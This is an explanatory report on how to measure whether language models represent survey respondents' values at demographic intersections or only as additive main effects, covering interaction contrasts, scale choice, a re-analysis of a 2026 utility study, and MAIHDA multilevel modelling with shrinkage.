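# Measuring whether language models represent values at demographic intersections or only main effects

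## What it means for a model to represent the values of a combined group

A large language model can give opinions when asked, and it can also predict the opinions another person would hold. Researchers compare both with value surveys, which ask thousands of people what they believe, approve of and want. Most of these comparisons examine one demographic variable at a time, such as gender or religion. But every respondent has a gender, a religion and an age at once, and single-variable comparisons cannot show whether a model's behaviour towards such a combination is equal to, more than or less than the sum of the separate effects.

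Suppose a researcher tells a model to answer a survey as a Black Republican, and one question is why many Black people in the United States cannot get ahead. In Pew Research Center's *10 facts about Black Republicans*, 44 percent of Black Republicans name racial discrimination as the main reason, against 73 percent of Black Democrats. The two groups are almost equally likely to report having experienced discrimination (79 and 80 percent), so party is associated with a large difference in how people explain a shared experience. Black and White Republicans also differ widely on whether Black people are treated less fairly than White people, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of the treatment of Black people in America* (2023).

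An audit of race alone would prompt the model with "Black" and compare its answers with those of all Black respondents. Only about one Black adult in ten identifies with or leans towards the Republican Party, so that benchmark is close to the figure for Black Democrats. An audit of party alone would compare the model's answers with those of all Republicans, who are mostly White. Neither audit prompts the model with both race and party, so a model could pass both and still answer for a Black Republican exactly as it would for any other Republican.

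The obvious remedy is to compare the model directly with real Black Republicans, but general surveys include few of them. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) points out that a single wave of a major American survey panel contains roughly thirty. With thirty respondents, a share of 44 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 points. Pew could publish its figures because it had surveyed Black adults specifically, 8,660 in one study and 3,912 in another.

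An *attribute* is a demographic variable, such as race or party, with its possible values. A *stratum* is everyone who shares the same values on two or more attributes, such as Black Republicans or Muslim women. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) prefer "stratum" to "group" in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* because it marks the label as provisional, adopted for an analyst's purpose, and does not suggest that the people under it are all alike. A *main effect* is the shift in an outcome that goes with one attribute value, averaged over the other attributes. For instance, the main effect of being Republican averages over Republicans of every race and age.

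A *persona prompt* is an instruction to answer as, or for, people with stated attributes. Rennard and Xypolopoulos mostly asked models to distribute 1,000 hypothetical respondents with a given profile among the answer options. As a check, they also had models answer as one person at a time. They compared the models' answers with those of the American Trends Panel, Pew's standing panel of US adults. Other studies in this area often use the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, or the European Social Survey, whose latest wave reached 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel.

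### Three things an audit can measure

Studies that all claim to measure whose values a model represents often measure different things.

Some studies measure *default resemblance*. The auditor gives the model survey questions with no identity in the prompt, then looks for the people whose answers are closest to the model's. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) did this for 60 demographic groups in the United States. Models trained only on raw text came closest to moderate-to-conservative people on low incomes, while models with further training on human ratings came closest to liberals on high incomes. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, applied the method to Europe with ten commercial models. They scored each respondent's agreement with the model from 0 to 1. Muslims scored 0.035 below the average, the largest shortfall of any social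 group in the study, and women scored about 0.01 above men. A test of a combined group would check whether Muslim women, for example, score what those two differences jointly predict. Wightman and colleagues found little sign of large groups that deviate from such predictions.

To measure *persona fidelity*, an auditor names the stratum in the prompt and compares the model's answers with those of the stratum's real members. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports a test with personas built from age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Party explained between 2.5 and 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as it does among real respondents, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at the high end. Models may therefore simulate the Black Republican persona poorly, but the ratios don't establish this, because a model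 could exaggerate the effect of party and still represent the effect of race accurately.

The way a prompt mentions a group can also affect how closely a model's answers match that group's. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey and varied how the prompt mentioned a country. On a scale from 0 to 1, telling GPT-5.4 that its user came from the country moved its answers 0.007 closer to the real survey answers. Asking it to answer as a person from there moved them 0.031 closer, and asking it to predict such a person's answer moved them 0.073 closer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no difference between the three. The study varied only country, but its results are a good reason not to pool data from prompts that describe the user with data from prompts that assign a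 role.

Other audits measure *treatment*, meaning how a model judges, scores or ranks people who belong to a stratum. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore. Without changing the qualifications, they added languages, hobbies, school activities and volunteering typical of eight strata (four ethnicities by two genders). A fair judge would prefer the altered résumé to the plain one half the time. Across 18 models, the judges tended to prefer résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men over those with markers of other strata. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill in psychological questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian personas. This measures what a model attributes to people, such as anxiety or depression, rather than the model's own values or a simulation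 that anyone could check against real answers.

A result on one of these targets does not carry over to another. A model whose default answers lie far from those of devout Muslims may still predict those answers well on request, and a model that predicts them well may still give a Muslim job applicant a lower rating. Experimental results also differ by target. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models eight personas, each with a single attribute, and checked whether the models' values moved in the direction that separates the real groups. They scored the match from −1 (opposite direction) to +1 (same direction). The average was +0.60 on a standard values questionnaire, but −0.03 when based on the probabilities the models assigned to various value-laden replies to everyday queries. The right-wing persona scored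 +0.70 on the questionnaire and −0.69 on the replies. The replies came from a fixed list, which differs from free conversation, but the list is unlikely to explain a reversal that large.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports a similar gap without personas. Across ten models, questionnaire values correlated only 0.32 with decisions in concrete scenarios. The correlation for the 47 human participants was 0.41, so a loose link between stated and enacted values is not specific to language models. Even studies that measure only treatment can disagree. The earlier audits of resource allocation that *FairFund-Bench* (2026) compares contradict one another for the same models, possibly because some showed the model one candidate at a time and others showed several.

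An auditor can't settle the matter by looking inside the model either, because a model can hold usable information about a combined group, such as Black Republicans, that barely affects its answers. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested whether differences between the internal representations of 169 two-attribute groups in Mistral-7B, a small open model, match differences in the groups' real survey answers. At the best locations in the model, they match fairly well. For race crossed with party, the correlation was between 0.41 and 0.52 after a correction for having picked the best location. Yet swapping the entire identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted answers by less than 2 percent of their error.

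### Adding, collapsing and exceeding the sum

Suppose identity A shifts the share of people who agree with a statement by 10 percentage points from the average, and identity B shifts it by 6 points in the same direction. A model could then predict any of several shares for people who are both A and B.

| Outcome for the pair | Shift from the average | Gap from the sum |
|---|---|---|
| The effects add | 16 points | 0 |
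| The model collapses onto A | 10 points | −6 |
| The pair has an extra effect | 22 points | +6 |

The 16 points are the *additive prediction*, which is the sum of the two main effects in this simple case. The right-hand column shows the *interaction*, the gap between the stratum's outcome and that prediction. *Collapse* means that a model with two identities in its prompt answers as if the prompt contained only one.

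A collapsed model represents less than a model of main effects does, because it has lost one of the two effects. An auditor who finds no effect specific to the combination therefore can't conclude that the model represents both main effects. Losing an effect doesn't always move the answer closer to the average, either. On the question about discrimination, being Black pushes the answer up and being Republican pushes it down. If the effects are +10 and −6, adding them gives +4, while collapse onto race gives +10 and collapse onto party gives −6, both of which are further from the average than the correct sum.

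Whether 16 is the right answer depends on the target. For persona fidelity, the model should match the real group, so if real people who are both A and B score 10 points, the additive answer of 16 is wrong. For treatment, the right answer is usually zero. When two applicants have the same qualifications, a 16-point penalty from two separate prejudices is no more acceptable than a 22-point penalty that includes an extra 6 points specific to the combination. The difference arguably matters little to the applicant, but it matters more to whoever has to fix the model, because correcting each prejudice separately would remove the 16 points and leave the extra 6.

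Auditors can easily mistake the sum of two separate effects for an extra effect of the combination. Rahul and colleagues give the example of a model that rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. A Muslim woman gets both increases. On a plot of anxiety against depression, she is 5 points from the reference person, compared with 3 for being a woman alone and 4 for being Muslim alone. An auditor who flags every combined group that fares worse than each of its component groups will flag Muslim women, even though the model has only added the two effects.

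### Crenshaw's claim and the regression term

The idea that a combination can exceed its parts comes from law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) argued that for Black women "the intersectional experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Her leading example was *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a seniority-based layoff. Five of them sued. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had been hiring women all along, though those women were white. It also dismissed the race claim and recommended merging it with another race case against the company. The court said the plaintiffs could sue over race or sex, "but not a combination of both".

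That is the legal equivalent of auditing race alone and party alone. Another of Crenshaw's cases, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, also involves the sample-size problem. The court would not let a Black woman represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to prove discrimination from statistics on Black women only, and there were too few of them for the statistics to prove it.

Crenshaw describes several patterns of discrimination, and only some of them are additive. She compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where an accident may come from one direction or from several at once. Black women, she writes, sometimes experience discrimination much as white women do, and sometimes much as Black men do. Often they experience the combined effects of both, and sometimes something that is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination." Rahul and colleagues use the sum as the baseline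 to exceed, and they say that this is their working definition, not the theory's.

Evans and colleagues explain why intersectionality should be kept separate from statistical interaction. They describe intersectionality as a theory of power, concerned with how systems such as racism, sexism and economic inequality interlock and what people at a given intersection experience as a result. An interaction in a regression is only the part of one measured outcome that the main effects leave unexplained. It captures how those experiences affect the outcome the researcher measured, not the experiences themselves. Black women may face a form of discrimination unique to them, and their answers to a question about trust in the police may still equal the sum of a race effect and a gender effect. So a failure to find an interaction "neither proves nor disproves the existence of intersectional experiences".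 Evans and colleagues conclude that intersectionality may serve better as a framework for posing questions than as a testable theory, even though they promote MAIHDA, a statistical method that estimates such interactions for hundreds of strata at once.

No result can count against the theory, which is some reason not to use it as a hypothesis about survey answers, but not an objection to its other uses in an empirical audit. Evans and colleagues also advise against using it as such a hypothesis. Similarly, Rennard and Xypolopoulos say their own test "neither captures nor contradicts" the structural account. Finding an interaction calls for the same caution, because the rating scale can produce one. When Rahul and colleagues built artificial data with no interaction, rounding the answers to whole points on a rating scale created some.

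## What adding up predicts for a combined group

An additive prediction needs a starting point and a unit. The example of identities A and B, with shifts of 10 and 6 points, assumed the average as the starting point and percentage points as the unit. Published audits differ in both. Either choice can change how large an interaction looks, and sometimes whether it is positive or negative. The main result of one 2026 study of language models depends almost entirely on the starting point.

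### The interaction contrast

Take a table with one attribute down the side, another across the top and a stratum's mean outcome in each cell. The average of a row or column is an attribute mean, such as the mean for women, and the average of the whole table is the grand mean. The additive prediction for a stratum is the sum of its two attribute means minus the grand mean. The subtraction is necessary because each attribute mean equals the grand mean plus a shift, so adding two of them counts the grand mean twice. The *interaction contrast* is whatever the prediction leaves over:

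interaction = stratum mean − first attribute mean − second attribute mean + grand mean

*Some Things You Learn Aren't So* (Rosnow and Rosenthal, 1995) illustrates the calculation with invented ratings of how well therapy worked. Female patients average +2 with a female therapist and 0 with a male one, while male patients average −1 with either. The mean for female patients is +1, the mean for female therapists is +0.5 and the grand mean is 0. Adding the first two means and subtracting the grand mean predicts +1.5 for female patients with female therapists. Their actual average is +2, so the interaction is +0.5. The average for male patients with male therapists is also 0.5 above its prediction, and the averages for the two mixed pairs are 0.5 below theirs.

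The four raw means combine the main effects with the interaction. The interaction alone is a half-point advantage for same-sex pairs and a half-point disadvantage for mixed pairs. Someone looking only at the means would probably conclude that the therapist's sex matters for women and makes no difference for men, which describes the means fairly but not the interaction. Even professionals often confuse the pattern of means with the interaction. Rosnow and Rosenthal cite a survey of 551 psychological researchers in which about a third gave a wrong answer on how to interpret an interaction.

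The formula works unmodified only if every stratum counts equally. Real populations have strata of unequal size, and using the formula on them can produce an apparent interaction where none exists. Imagine 100 people: 45 White Democrats, 45 White Republicans, 9 Black Democrats and 1 Black Republican. Suppose their rates of agreement with a statement are additive, at 50, 30, 70 and 50 percent respectively. If each person counts once, the mean is 68 percent for Black people, 30.4 for Republicans and 42.8 overall. The formula then predicts 55.6 percent for Black Republicans, which is 5.6 points too high. The error arises because nine of the ten Black people are Democrats, so the mean for Black people already includes a party effect.

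One solution is to give each stratum the same weight, which brings the prediction back to 50. Rosnow and Rosenthal recommend this when in doubt, and reserve weighting by size for cases where the unequal numbers reflect the population and the analyst wants the averages to reflect it too. Another solution is to fit a regression with a separate coefficient for each attribute value and no interaction terms. Rahul and colleagues do this in their audit of invented Indian personas with six attributes each. Their regression also adjusts for the other four attributes, so a stratum that happens to contain many poor personas does not appear to show an interaction just for that reason. When every combination is equally common and only two attributes vary, their measure reduces to the size of the interaction contrast.

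### Counting from a reference group

Epidemiologists usually use people with neither of the two characteristics as the reference group. They take the outcome for people with both, subtract the outcome for each group with only one, and add back the outcome for people with neither. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Attributing Effects to Interactions*, call this the standard interaction contrast, but Rahul and colleagues use the same name for the version based on averages. An auditor who reads that a study "computed the interaction contrast" therefore has to check which version it used.

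With two attributes of two values each, the choice hardly matters, because the reference-group figure is four times the figure based on averages (2 instead of 0.5 in the therapy example). It is larger because the averages already contain a share of the combined group's own surplus.

When an attribute has more values, such as four racial groups, the choice matters a good deal. Egami and Imai (2019) prove in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments* that the relative sizes of reference-group interactions depend on the reference chosen, while the relative sizes of interactions based on averages don't. An analyst who starts from White men may find the largest interaction in a different stratum than one who starts from Black men. Egami and Imai object that gender, race, religion and occupation have no natural baseline like "no drug" in a drug trial. They also show that if all the interactions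 of one kind are zero, so are all those of the other. The choice of reference therefore cannot create an interaction in a perfectly additive table, but in other tables it can change which interactions look important.

Reference groups are still useful for specific comparisons. If an employer's hiring model favours White men, the gap between White men and each other stratum is worth reporting. But these gaps shouldn't be used to rank combinations by how strongly they interact.

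Audits of language models often have a third candidate for the starting point, an unmarked label such as "people in general" or a prompt with no identity at all. Several studies suggest that this starting point isn't neutral. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), open models given no demographic information matched the judgements of White annotators better than those of Black annotators. The average gap on the study's alignment measure was 0.089 for models trained only on raw text and 0.047 for models tuned to follow instructions. The models matched men and women about equally well. In *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025), answers to prompts without demographics tended to be closest to those for middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born and Caucasian personas. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites a similar finding by Ghosh and Caliskan for image generation, where the prompt "a person" produced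 images most similar to light-skinned Western men.

An unmarked label therefore behaves more like another group of unspecified make-up than like an average. Any difference between that group and the true average of the strata becomes part of the supposed interactions.

### Percentages or log-odds

Suppose 10 percent of a reference group agree with a statement, as do 30 percent of people with identity A and 40 percent of people with identity B. On the percentage scale, A adds 20 points and B adds 30, so addition predicts 60 percent agreement among people with both identities.

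The other common unit is log-odds. The odds of agreement are the share who agree divided by the share who don't, so 10 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. A multiplies those odds by about 3.9 and B multiplies them by 6. Applying both gives odds of about 2.6 to 1, or 72 percent. This is the additive prediction on the log-odds scale, because adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds.

If 66 percent of people with both identities agree, they are 6 points above one prediction and 6 points below the other. An auditor using the lower prediction would report that the identities reinforce each other, while one using the higher prediction would report that they partly cancel, and both would have calculated correctly. A third might multiply the percentages themselves. Since A triples agreement and B quadruples it, that method predicts 120 percent, which is impossible.

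*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives an example of such a reversal in real data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11 percent for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.67 percent with asbestos alone, 0.95 percent with smoking alone and 4.50 percent with both. The combined risk is 2.99 percentage points above the additive prediction, but only 0.78 times what multiplying the separate effects predicts. Using odds instead of risks gives nearly the same ratio (0.80).

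VanderWeele and Knol point out that if both factors have any effect, they must interact on at least one of two scales, the additive or the multiplicative. Saying only that two identities interact therefore adds little to saying that both matter. An interaction can be informative when the auditor had a reason to choose the scale on which it appears.

Differences in percentage points are the right measure when the number of people affected is what matters. In one of VanderWeele and Knol's examples, a drug raises the cure rate from 2 to 5 percent in people with one version of a gene and from 4 to 10 percent in people with the other. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, so there is no interaction when the effect is measured as a ratio. But 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. The same applies to an audit of how a model treats job applicants, because a difference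 in percentage points is the number of extra applicants it turns away out of every 100.

Adding log-odds is easier to defend than adding percentages when shares are near 0 or 100 percent. If 90 percent of the reference group agree and each identity raises that to 97, adding percentages predicts 104 percent for the combined group, while adding log-odds predicts about 99. An auditor using percentages would record a negative interaction only because agreement cannot exceed 100 percent. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* warns of this problem for yes-or-no outcomes and for any scale with a floor or ceiling. Converting answers into agreement scores can also create interactions, as rounding can.

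Log-odds also suit a model in which each person has an underlying attitude and agrees once it passes a threshold. Two identities could then shift the attitude by fixed amounts even though the resulting percentages don't add. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued generally that response probabilities matter only for what they reveal about an underlying quantity, so a researcher has to specify how the two are related before interpreting an interaction. A theory of how the causes operate can also settle the choice of scale. *Annual Research Review*, on developmental disorders, favors a multiplicative scale for its own theory, in which early risk factors create a vulnerable subgroup and later factors act on that subgroup. It accepts absolute differences for public health.

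Convenience is a worse reason for using log-odds, and probably a more common one. Standard software for yes-or-no outcomes reports interactions on that scale by default. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, 61 percent of which examined interactions or differences in effect between subgroups. Only one reported an interaction on the additive scale. They recommend reporting both scales, which takes an auditor almost no extra work.

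Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the answers in the same order. For example, if being a Republican lowered agreement among Black respondents and raised it among White ones, no such change could make the effects add. These crossover interactions are the safest to report without a long defence of the choice of scale. To test persona fidelity, an auditor should at least compute the human and simulated interactions on the same scale. A model that reproduces every human percentage will match the human interactions on every scale.

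### Sainath's study of 15 groups

In *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies*, Sainath (2026) examined how three small open models value different groups of people. In this report's terms, the study measures treatment. Sainath concluded that intersectional values "do not combine additively", and that audits of gender and race alone exaggerate the largest gap between combined groups.

The 15 groups were four racial labels (White, Asian, Hispanic and Black), the labels "men" and "women", the eight combinations of race and gender, and "people in general". Within each of eight policy domains, a model had to choose between two groups. Sainath used the probabilities the model assigned to the two options, not just its final choice, so the measure captures weak preferences as well as strong ones. The models favoured option A, giving it an average probability between 0.66 and 0.79. To cancel this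 bias, Sainath presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Sainath then converted the pairwise preferences into a single number per group, using a method Thurstone introduced in 1927. The method assumes that each group's utility varies randomly from one comparison to the next, so the further apart two groups' average utilities are, the more often the group with the higher average is preferred. Sainath set the utility of "people in general" to zero.

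Qwen-2.5, Mistral and LLaMA-3.1, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, produced nearly the same ranking (rank correlations of at least 0.93). White men came last in all three, and Black women came first among the eight strata. Sainath calls the order compensatory because it inverts real-world advantage. The order was broadly stable across the policy domains and also held, with more reshuffling in the middle, when descriptions such as "females from a community that faces both racial and gender-based barriers" replaced the labels. The models without instruction tuning produced almost the same ranking, but the tuned versions spread the groups 3.6 to 7.3 times further apart.

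Sainath tested for additivity by adding the utility of a gender label to that of a racial label and comparing the sum with the utility of the combined group. In all three models, each of the eight combined groups had a higher utility than the sum for its two labels, so all 24 residuals were positive. The residuals were about 2.2 times as large for male groups as for female groups.

Sainath then compared gaps between groups. If the effects add up, the gap between Black women and White men should equal the gap between the labels "women" and "men" plus the gap between "Black" and "White".

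| Model | Sum of the two label gaps | Actual gap | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 5.17 | 4.12 | 26% |
| Mistral | 2.61 | 1.87 | 40% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 2.78 | 2.04 | 37% |

Sainath acknowledges that larger models may behave differently, that the groups reflect American categories and include only two genders, and that policy questions may encourage compensatory answers. A more basic difficulty is that the calculation assumes a model's response to the word "men" is its average response to White, Asian, Hispanic and Black men. This assumption can be checked against the study's own figures.

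### The same figures measured from the averages

The table below is this report's own calculation from the utilities that Sainath gives for Qwen. It takes each attribute mean from the eight strata and does not use the single labels. The last column shows the interaction for women. The interaction for men of the same race has the same size and the opposite sign.

| | Men | Women | Mean | Interaction (women) |
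|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −3.48 | −2.13 | −2.81 | +0.11 |
| Asian | −1.51 | −0.30 | −0.91 | +0.04 |
| Hispanic | −0.98 | 0.22 | −0.38 | +0.04 |
| Black | −0.13 | 0.63 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| Mean | −1.53 | −0.40 | −0.96 | 0 |

The strata turn out to be almost perfectly additive. Race accounts for about 80 percent of the variance between them, gender for just under 20 percent and interaction for about 0.75 percent. For the widest gap, addition predicts 4.19 and the actual figure is 4.11, so the overstatement shrinks from 26 percent to about 2 percent. The same calculation gives interaction shares of about 0.8 percent for Mistral and 0.4 percent for LLaMA. (For Mistral, the study's text and chart disagree about the utility of Black women. The calculation uses the chart's −0.28, which fits the published gap.)

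A small interaction remains in Qwen. Women have a higher utility than men of the same race by 1.35 among White people, 1.21 among Asian people, 1.20 among Hispanic people and 0.76 among Black people. Eight point estimates aren't enough to tell whether the gap really differs by race or the variation is just noise. The interaction is small on the utility scale, but the same utilities could produce larger interactions in choice probabilities, which flatten out as they approach 0 and 1.

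These figures also illustrate Egami and Imai's theorem. With White men as the reference group, the interaction for Asian women is −0.14. With Black men as the reference group, it is +0.45, three times as large and opposite in sign. Measured from the averages, it is +0.04.

Most of the pattern in Sainath's residuals arises because "people in general" has a utility of zero while Qwen's eight strata average −0.96. Suppose the strata were perfectly additive and each single label had exactly the average utility of its strata. Adding two labels would then count the −0.96 twice, so all eight residuals would be +0.96. Any model that rates "people in general" well above the average stratum would therefore be expected to produce all positive residuals, as Sainath found, whether or not identities interact.

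The overstated gap comes from the single labels, mainly "men", and not from the zero point, which cancels out when one utility is subtracted from another. Qwen's utility for "men" is −2.53, a full point below the average of −1.53 for the four male strata. It is lower than the utility of Asian, Hispanic or Black men, and even of White women. Replacing the utility for "men" with the average of the male strata reduces the predicted gap from 5.17 to about 4.17, which removes nearly all of the overstatement. The other three labels also differ from their averages, but those differences almost cancel in this sum.

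The larger residuals of the male strata have the same kind of explanation. Averaged over the four races, interactions cancel out within each gender, and the racial labels contribute equally to men and women. The difference between the average male and female residuals therefore depends only on how far the labels "men" and "women" lie from the averages of their strata. Sainath also reports that a gender direction in the models' internal representations predicts the residuals, with correlations of about −0.95 to −0.97. Any direction that separates men from women would predict the residuals well because the two gender labels are off by different amounts, so these correlations need not be evidence about intersections.

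It is less clear why Qwen rates "men" so much lower than the average of its male strata. One possibility is that the word alone mostly evokes White men, in line with the evidence that unmarked prompts lean towards White people. A mixture of about 64 percent White men, with the rest split equally among the other three groups, would produce −2.53. But this explanation fits LLaMA poorly. LLaMA's larger departure is for "women", which it rates at −0.19, while the average of its female strata is −0.59. If "women" mostly evoked White women, whom LLaMA rates lowest among women, the label should fall below that average. Another possibility is that when a prompt names only gender, the model chooses by gender, which pushes men down and women up. That would fit both models, though nobody has tested it.

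Sainath's practical warning still holds, because an auditor who asks about "men", "women", "Black" and "White" people and adds up the gaps will overstate the distance between Black women and White men by 26 to 40 percent in these three models. But the figures don't support the explanation that the combined effect of identities is less than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction in Qwen is so small that correcting gender and race separately would reduce the gap between Black women and White men from 4.11 to about −0.07.

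Auditors should therefore still question models about combined groups, if only to get main effects they can trust. With two genders and four races, this takes eight labels instead of six. They can also keep the single labels and report how far the result for each one is from the average for the combined groups it covers, since many real prompts mention only one attribute. The same check is useful for persona prompts, because a model told only to answer as a woman may not give the average of the answers it would give separately as a White, Asian, Hispanic or Black woman.

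## Separating additive effects from interactions with a multilevel model

With eight strata, as in Sainath's study, an auditor can check by hand whether the effects of gender and race are additive. This is usually harder with a value survey. Two genders, five religions, four age bands and three levels of education produce 120 strata, some with thousands of respondents and others with three. An auditor could still compute an interaction contrast for every stratum, but the largest contrasts would tend to come from the smallest strata, whose averages are the noisiest.

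*Multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy* (MAIHDA) is a method for tables like this. It adapts the multilevel models that researchers use to separate differences between schools from differences between pupils at the same school, putting strata in the place of schools. Evans and colleagues trace this idea to a 2015 dissertation by Evans. *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes* (Van Dusen, Cian and colleagues, 2024) notes that Jones, Johnston and Manley independently used a similar technique on voting rates in 2016. The acronym comes from a commentary by the epidemiologist Juan Merlo. According to *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity*, Merlo presented the analysis of strata as one use of a broader framework that epidemiologists had developed for neighbourhoods and institutions.

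### The two models

The analyst first gives every combination of attribute values its own stratum, so that each respondent belongs to exactly one. The first model ignores what the strata have in common:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the outcome for person i in stratum j, and β₀ is an overall average. The term uⱼ is the distance between that average and the mean of stratum j, and eᵢⱼ is the distance between the stratum's mean and the person. The model assumes that both kinds of distance follow a bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates a variance for each. The *variance partition coefficient* (VPC) compares the two:

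VPC = between-stratum variance ÷ (between-stratum variance + within-stratum variance)

A VPC of 0 percent means that all strata have the same mean, and a VPC of 100 percent means that everyone in a stratum has the same outcome. The VPC is also the correlation between the outcomes of two people picked at random from the same stratum.

The second model adds the main effects:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁x₁ⱼ + … + βₚxₚⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

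Each x is 1 or 0 and marks a single attribute value, such as being a woman or being Muslim, never a combination. The terms before uⱼ therefore add up to the additive prediction for the stratum, and uⱼ is now the gap between the stratum's mean and that prediction. This *stratum residual* is MAIHDA's estimate of the interaction. It combines all the interactions that affect the stratum, whether they involve two attributes or five.

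The between-stratum variance normally falls from the first model to the second, because the main effects account for some of it. The *proportional change in variance* (PCV) is the size of that fall:

PCV = (variance in the first model − variance in the second) ÷ variance in the first model

A PCV of 90 percent means that main effects account for 90 percent of the variance between strata and interactions for the other 10. *The statistical advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy* (Leckie, Bell and colleagues, 2025) reports that most applications find a VPC between 1 and 20 percent and a PCV between 60 and 95 percent. Mostly additive results are therefore normal in studies of people. For example, *Sociodemographic inequalities in student achievement* (Prior, Evans and colleagues, 2022) found large differences in test results between 144 strata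 of London pupils, and these differences were mainly additive at both age 11 and age 16.

Some analysts add the attributes to the model one at a time to see which matter most. He, Terry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers using multilevel analysis*, did this for 320 strata of Canadian adults. Age alone accounted for 48 percent of the between-stratum variance in having a regular provider, immigration status for 18 percent and gender for 5 percent. The VPC was 23 percent with no main effects and 6 percent with all five.

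That outcome was a yes or a no, so the models predicted log-odds. A logistic model doesn't estimate a within-stratum variance, and analysts usually set it to 3.29, the variance of the standard logistic distribution. To make the interactions easier to read, Evans and colleagues compute the difference in percentage points between each stratum's predictions with and without uⱼ. But the baseline still adds effects in log-odds, so a stratum with no interaction by this calculation can differ from the sum of the separate percentage-point effects. An auditor who cares about additivity in percentage points has to test it separately.

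### An example with 384 strata

The tutorial by Evans and colleagues applies the two models to simulated data on 33,000 people. The outcome is HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar used to diagnose diabetes. Combining two sexes, three racial and ethnic groups, and four levels each of education, income and age gives 384 strata. Because the data are simulated, though loosely based on a real American survey, the results illustrate the method and are not findings about diabetes.

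| | First model | With main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Between-stratum variance | 9.33 | 0.80 |
| Within-stratum variance | 90.26 | 90.27 |
| VPC | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| PCV | – | 91.4% |

The within-stratum variance hardly changes because everyone in a stratum has the same attributes, so the main effects can't explain differences among them. Converting the outcome to a yes-or-no diagnosis gives nearly the same results, with a VPC of 10.7 percent and a PCV of 92.2 percent.

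The stratum with the highest predicted rate of diabetes (40.5 percent) consists of Black women aged 60 or over with little education and a low-to-middle income. Their high blood sugar is mostly the sum of additive effects, though it may look like an interaction because women in the data generally have slightly lower blood sugar than men. The baseline for blood sugar is 38.03. Being Black adds 4.45, being 60 or over adds 5.50 and the income level adds 0.18, while being a woman subtracts 0.52. The total is 47.6, and the final estimate for the stratum is 48.1, which is more than 7 points above the average. The residual is therefore only about +0.5. Ranking strata by outcome can produce a completely different order from ranking them by residual, so an audit should publish both.

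A high PCV doesn't rule out an important exception either. If 383 strata were additive and one was not, the PCV would still be close to 100 percent. Evans and colleagues recommend plotting all the residuals in order, with their uncertainty, to find such cases.

### What shrinkage does to small strata

In an invented example, an auditor scores how closely each survey respondent agrees with a language model, from 0 to 1. In the first model, the between-stratum variance is 0.0006 and the within-stratum variance is 0.0094, which gives a VPC of 6 percent. Adding the main effects reduces the between-stratum variance to 0.00006, so the PCV is 90 percent. The remaining between-stratum standard deviation is about 0.008, so a typical stratum is less than a hundredth of the scale away from its additive prediction.

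Now suppose that Muslim women score 0.03 below the additive prediction, about four times the typical interaction. MAIHDA doesn't report the raw gap of −0.03. It multiplies the gap by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how many people the stratum contains:

share kept = interaction variance ÷ (interaction variance + within-stratum variance ÷ number of people)

| Muslim women in the survey | Standard error of their mean | Share of the gap kept | Reported interaction |
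|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.031 | 6% | −0.002 |
| 30 | 0.018 | 16% | −0.005 |
| 200 | 0.007 | 56% | −0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 86% | −0.026 |

This is *shrinkage*, and it is justified because with ten respondents, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.03 about a third of the time. Among 120 strata, several would probably show a large gap just because they have few respondents, so an auditor who reported raw gaps would be reporting noise.

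The drawback is that the model can miss a real effect in a rare group. In a stratum of ten respondents, the 95 percent interval would exclude zero only if the raw gap were at least about 0.25, more than eight times the supposed effect. With 200 respondents, a raw gap of 0.018 would be enough. So if Muslim women do score 0.03 below the additive prediction, the model will almost always detect the difference in a survey with 200 of them but almost never in a survey with ten.

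The formula also depends on how large the interactions are in the other strata. If nearly all of them are close to zero, the interaction variance will be tiny, and the model will shrink a single real exception as heavily as it shrinks noise. In the tutorial's simulated data, a stratum needs about 113 people to keep half its raw interaction, and 72 percent of the strata have fewer than 100.

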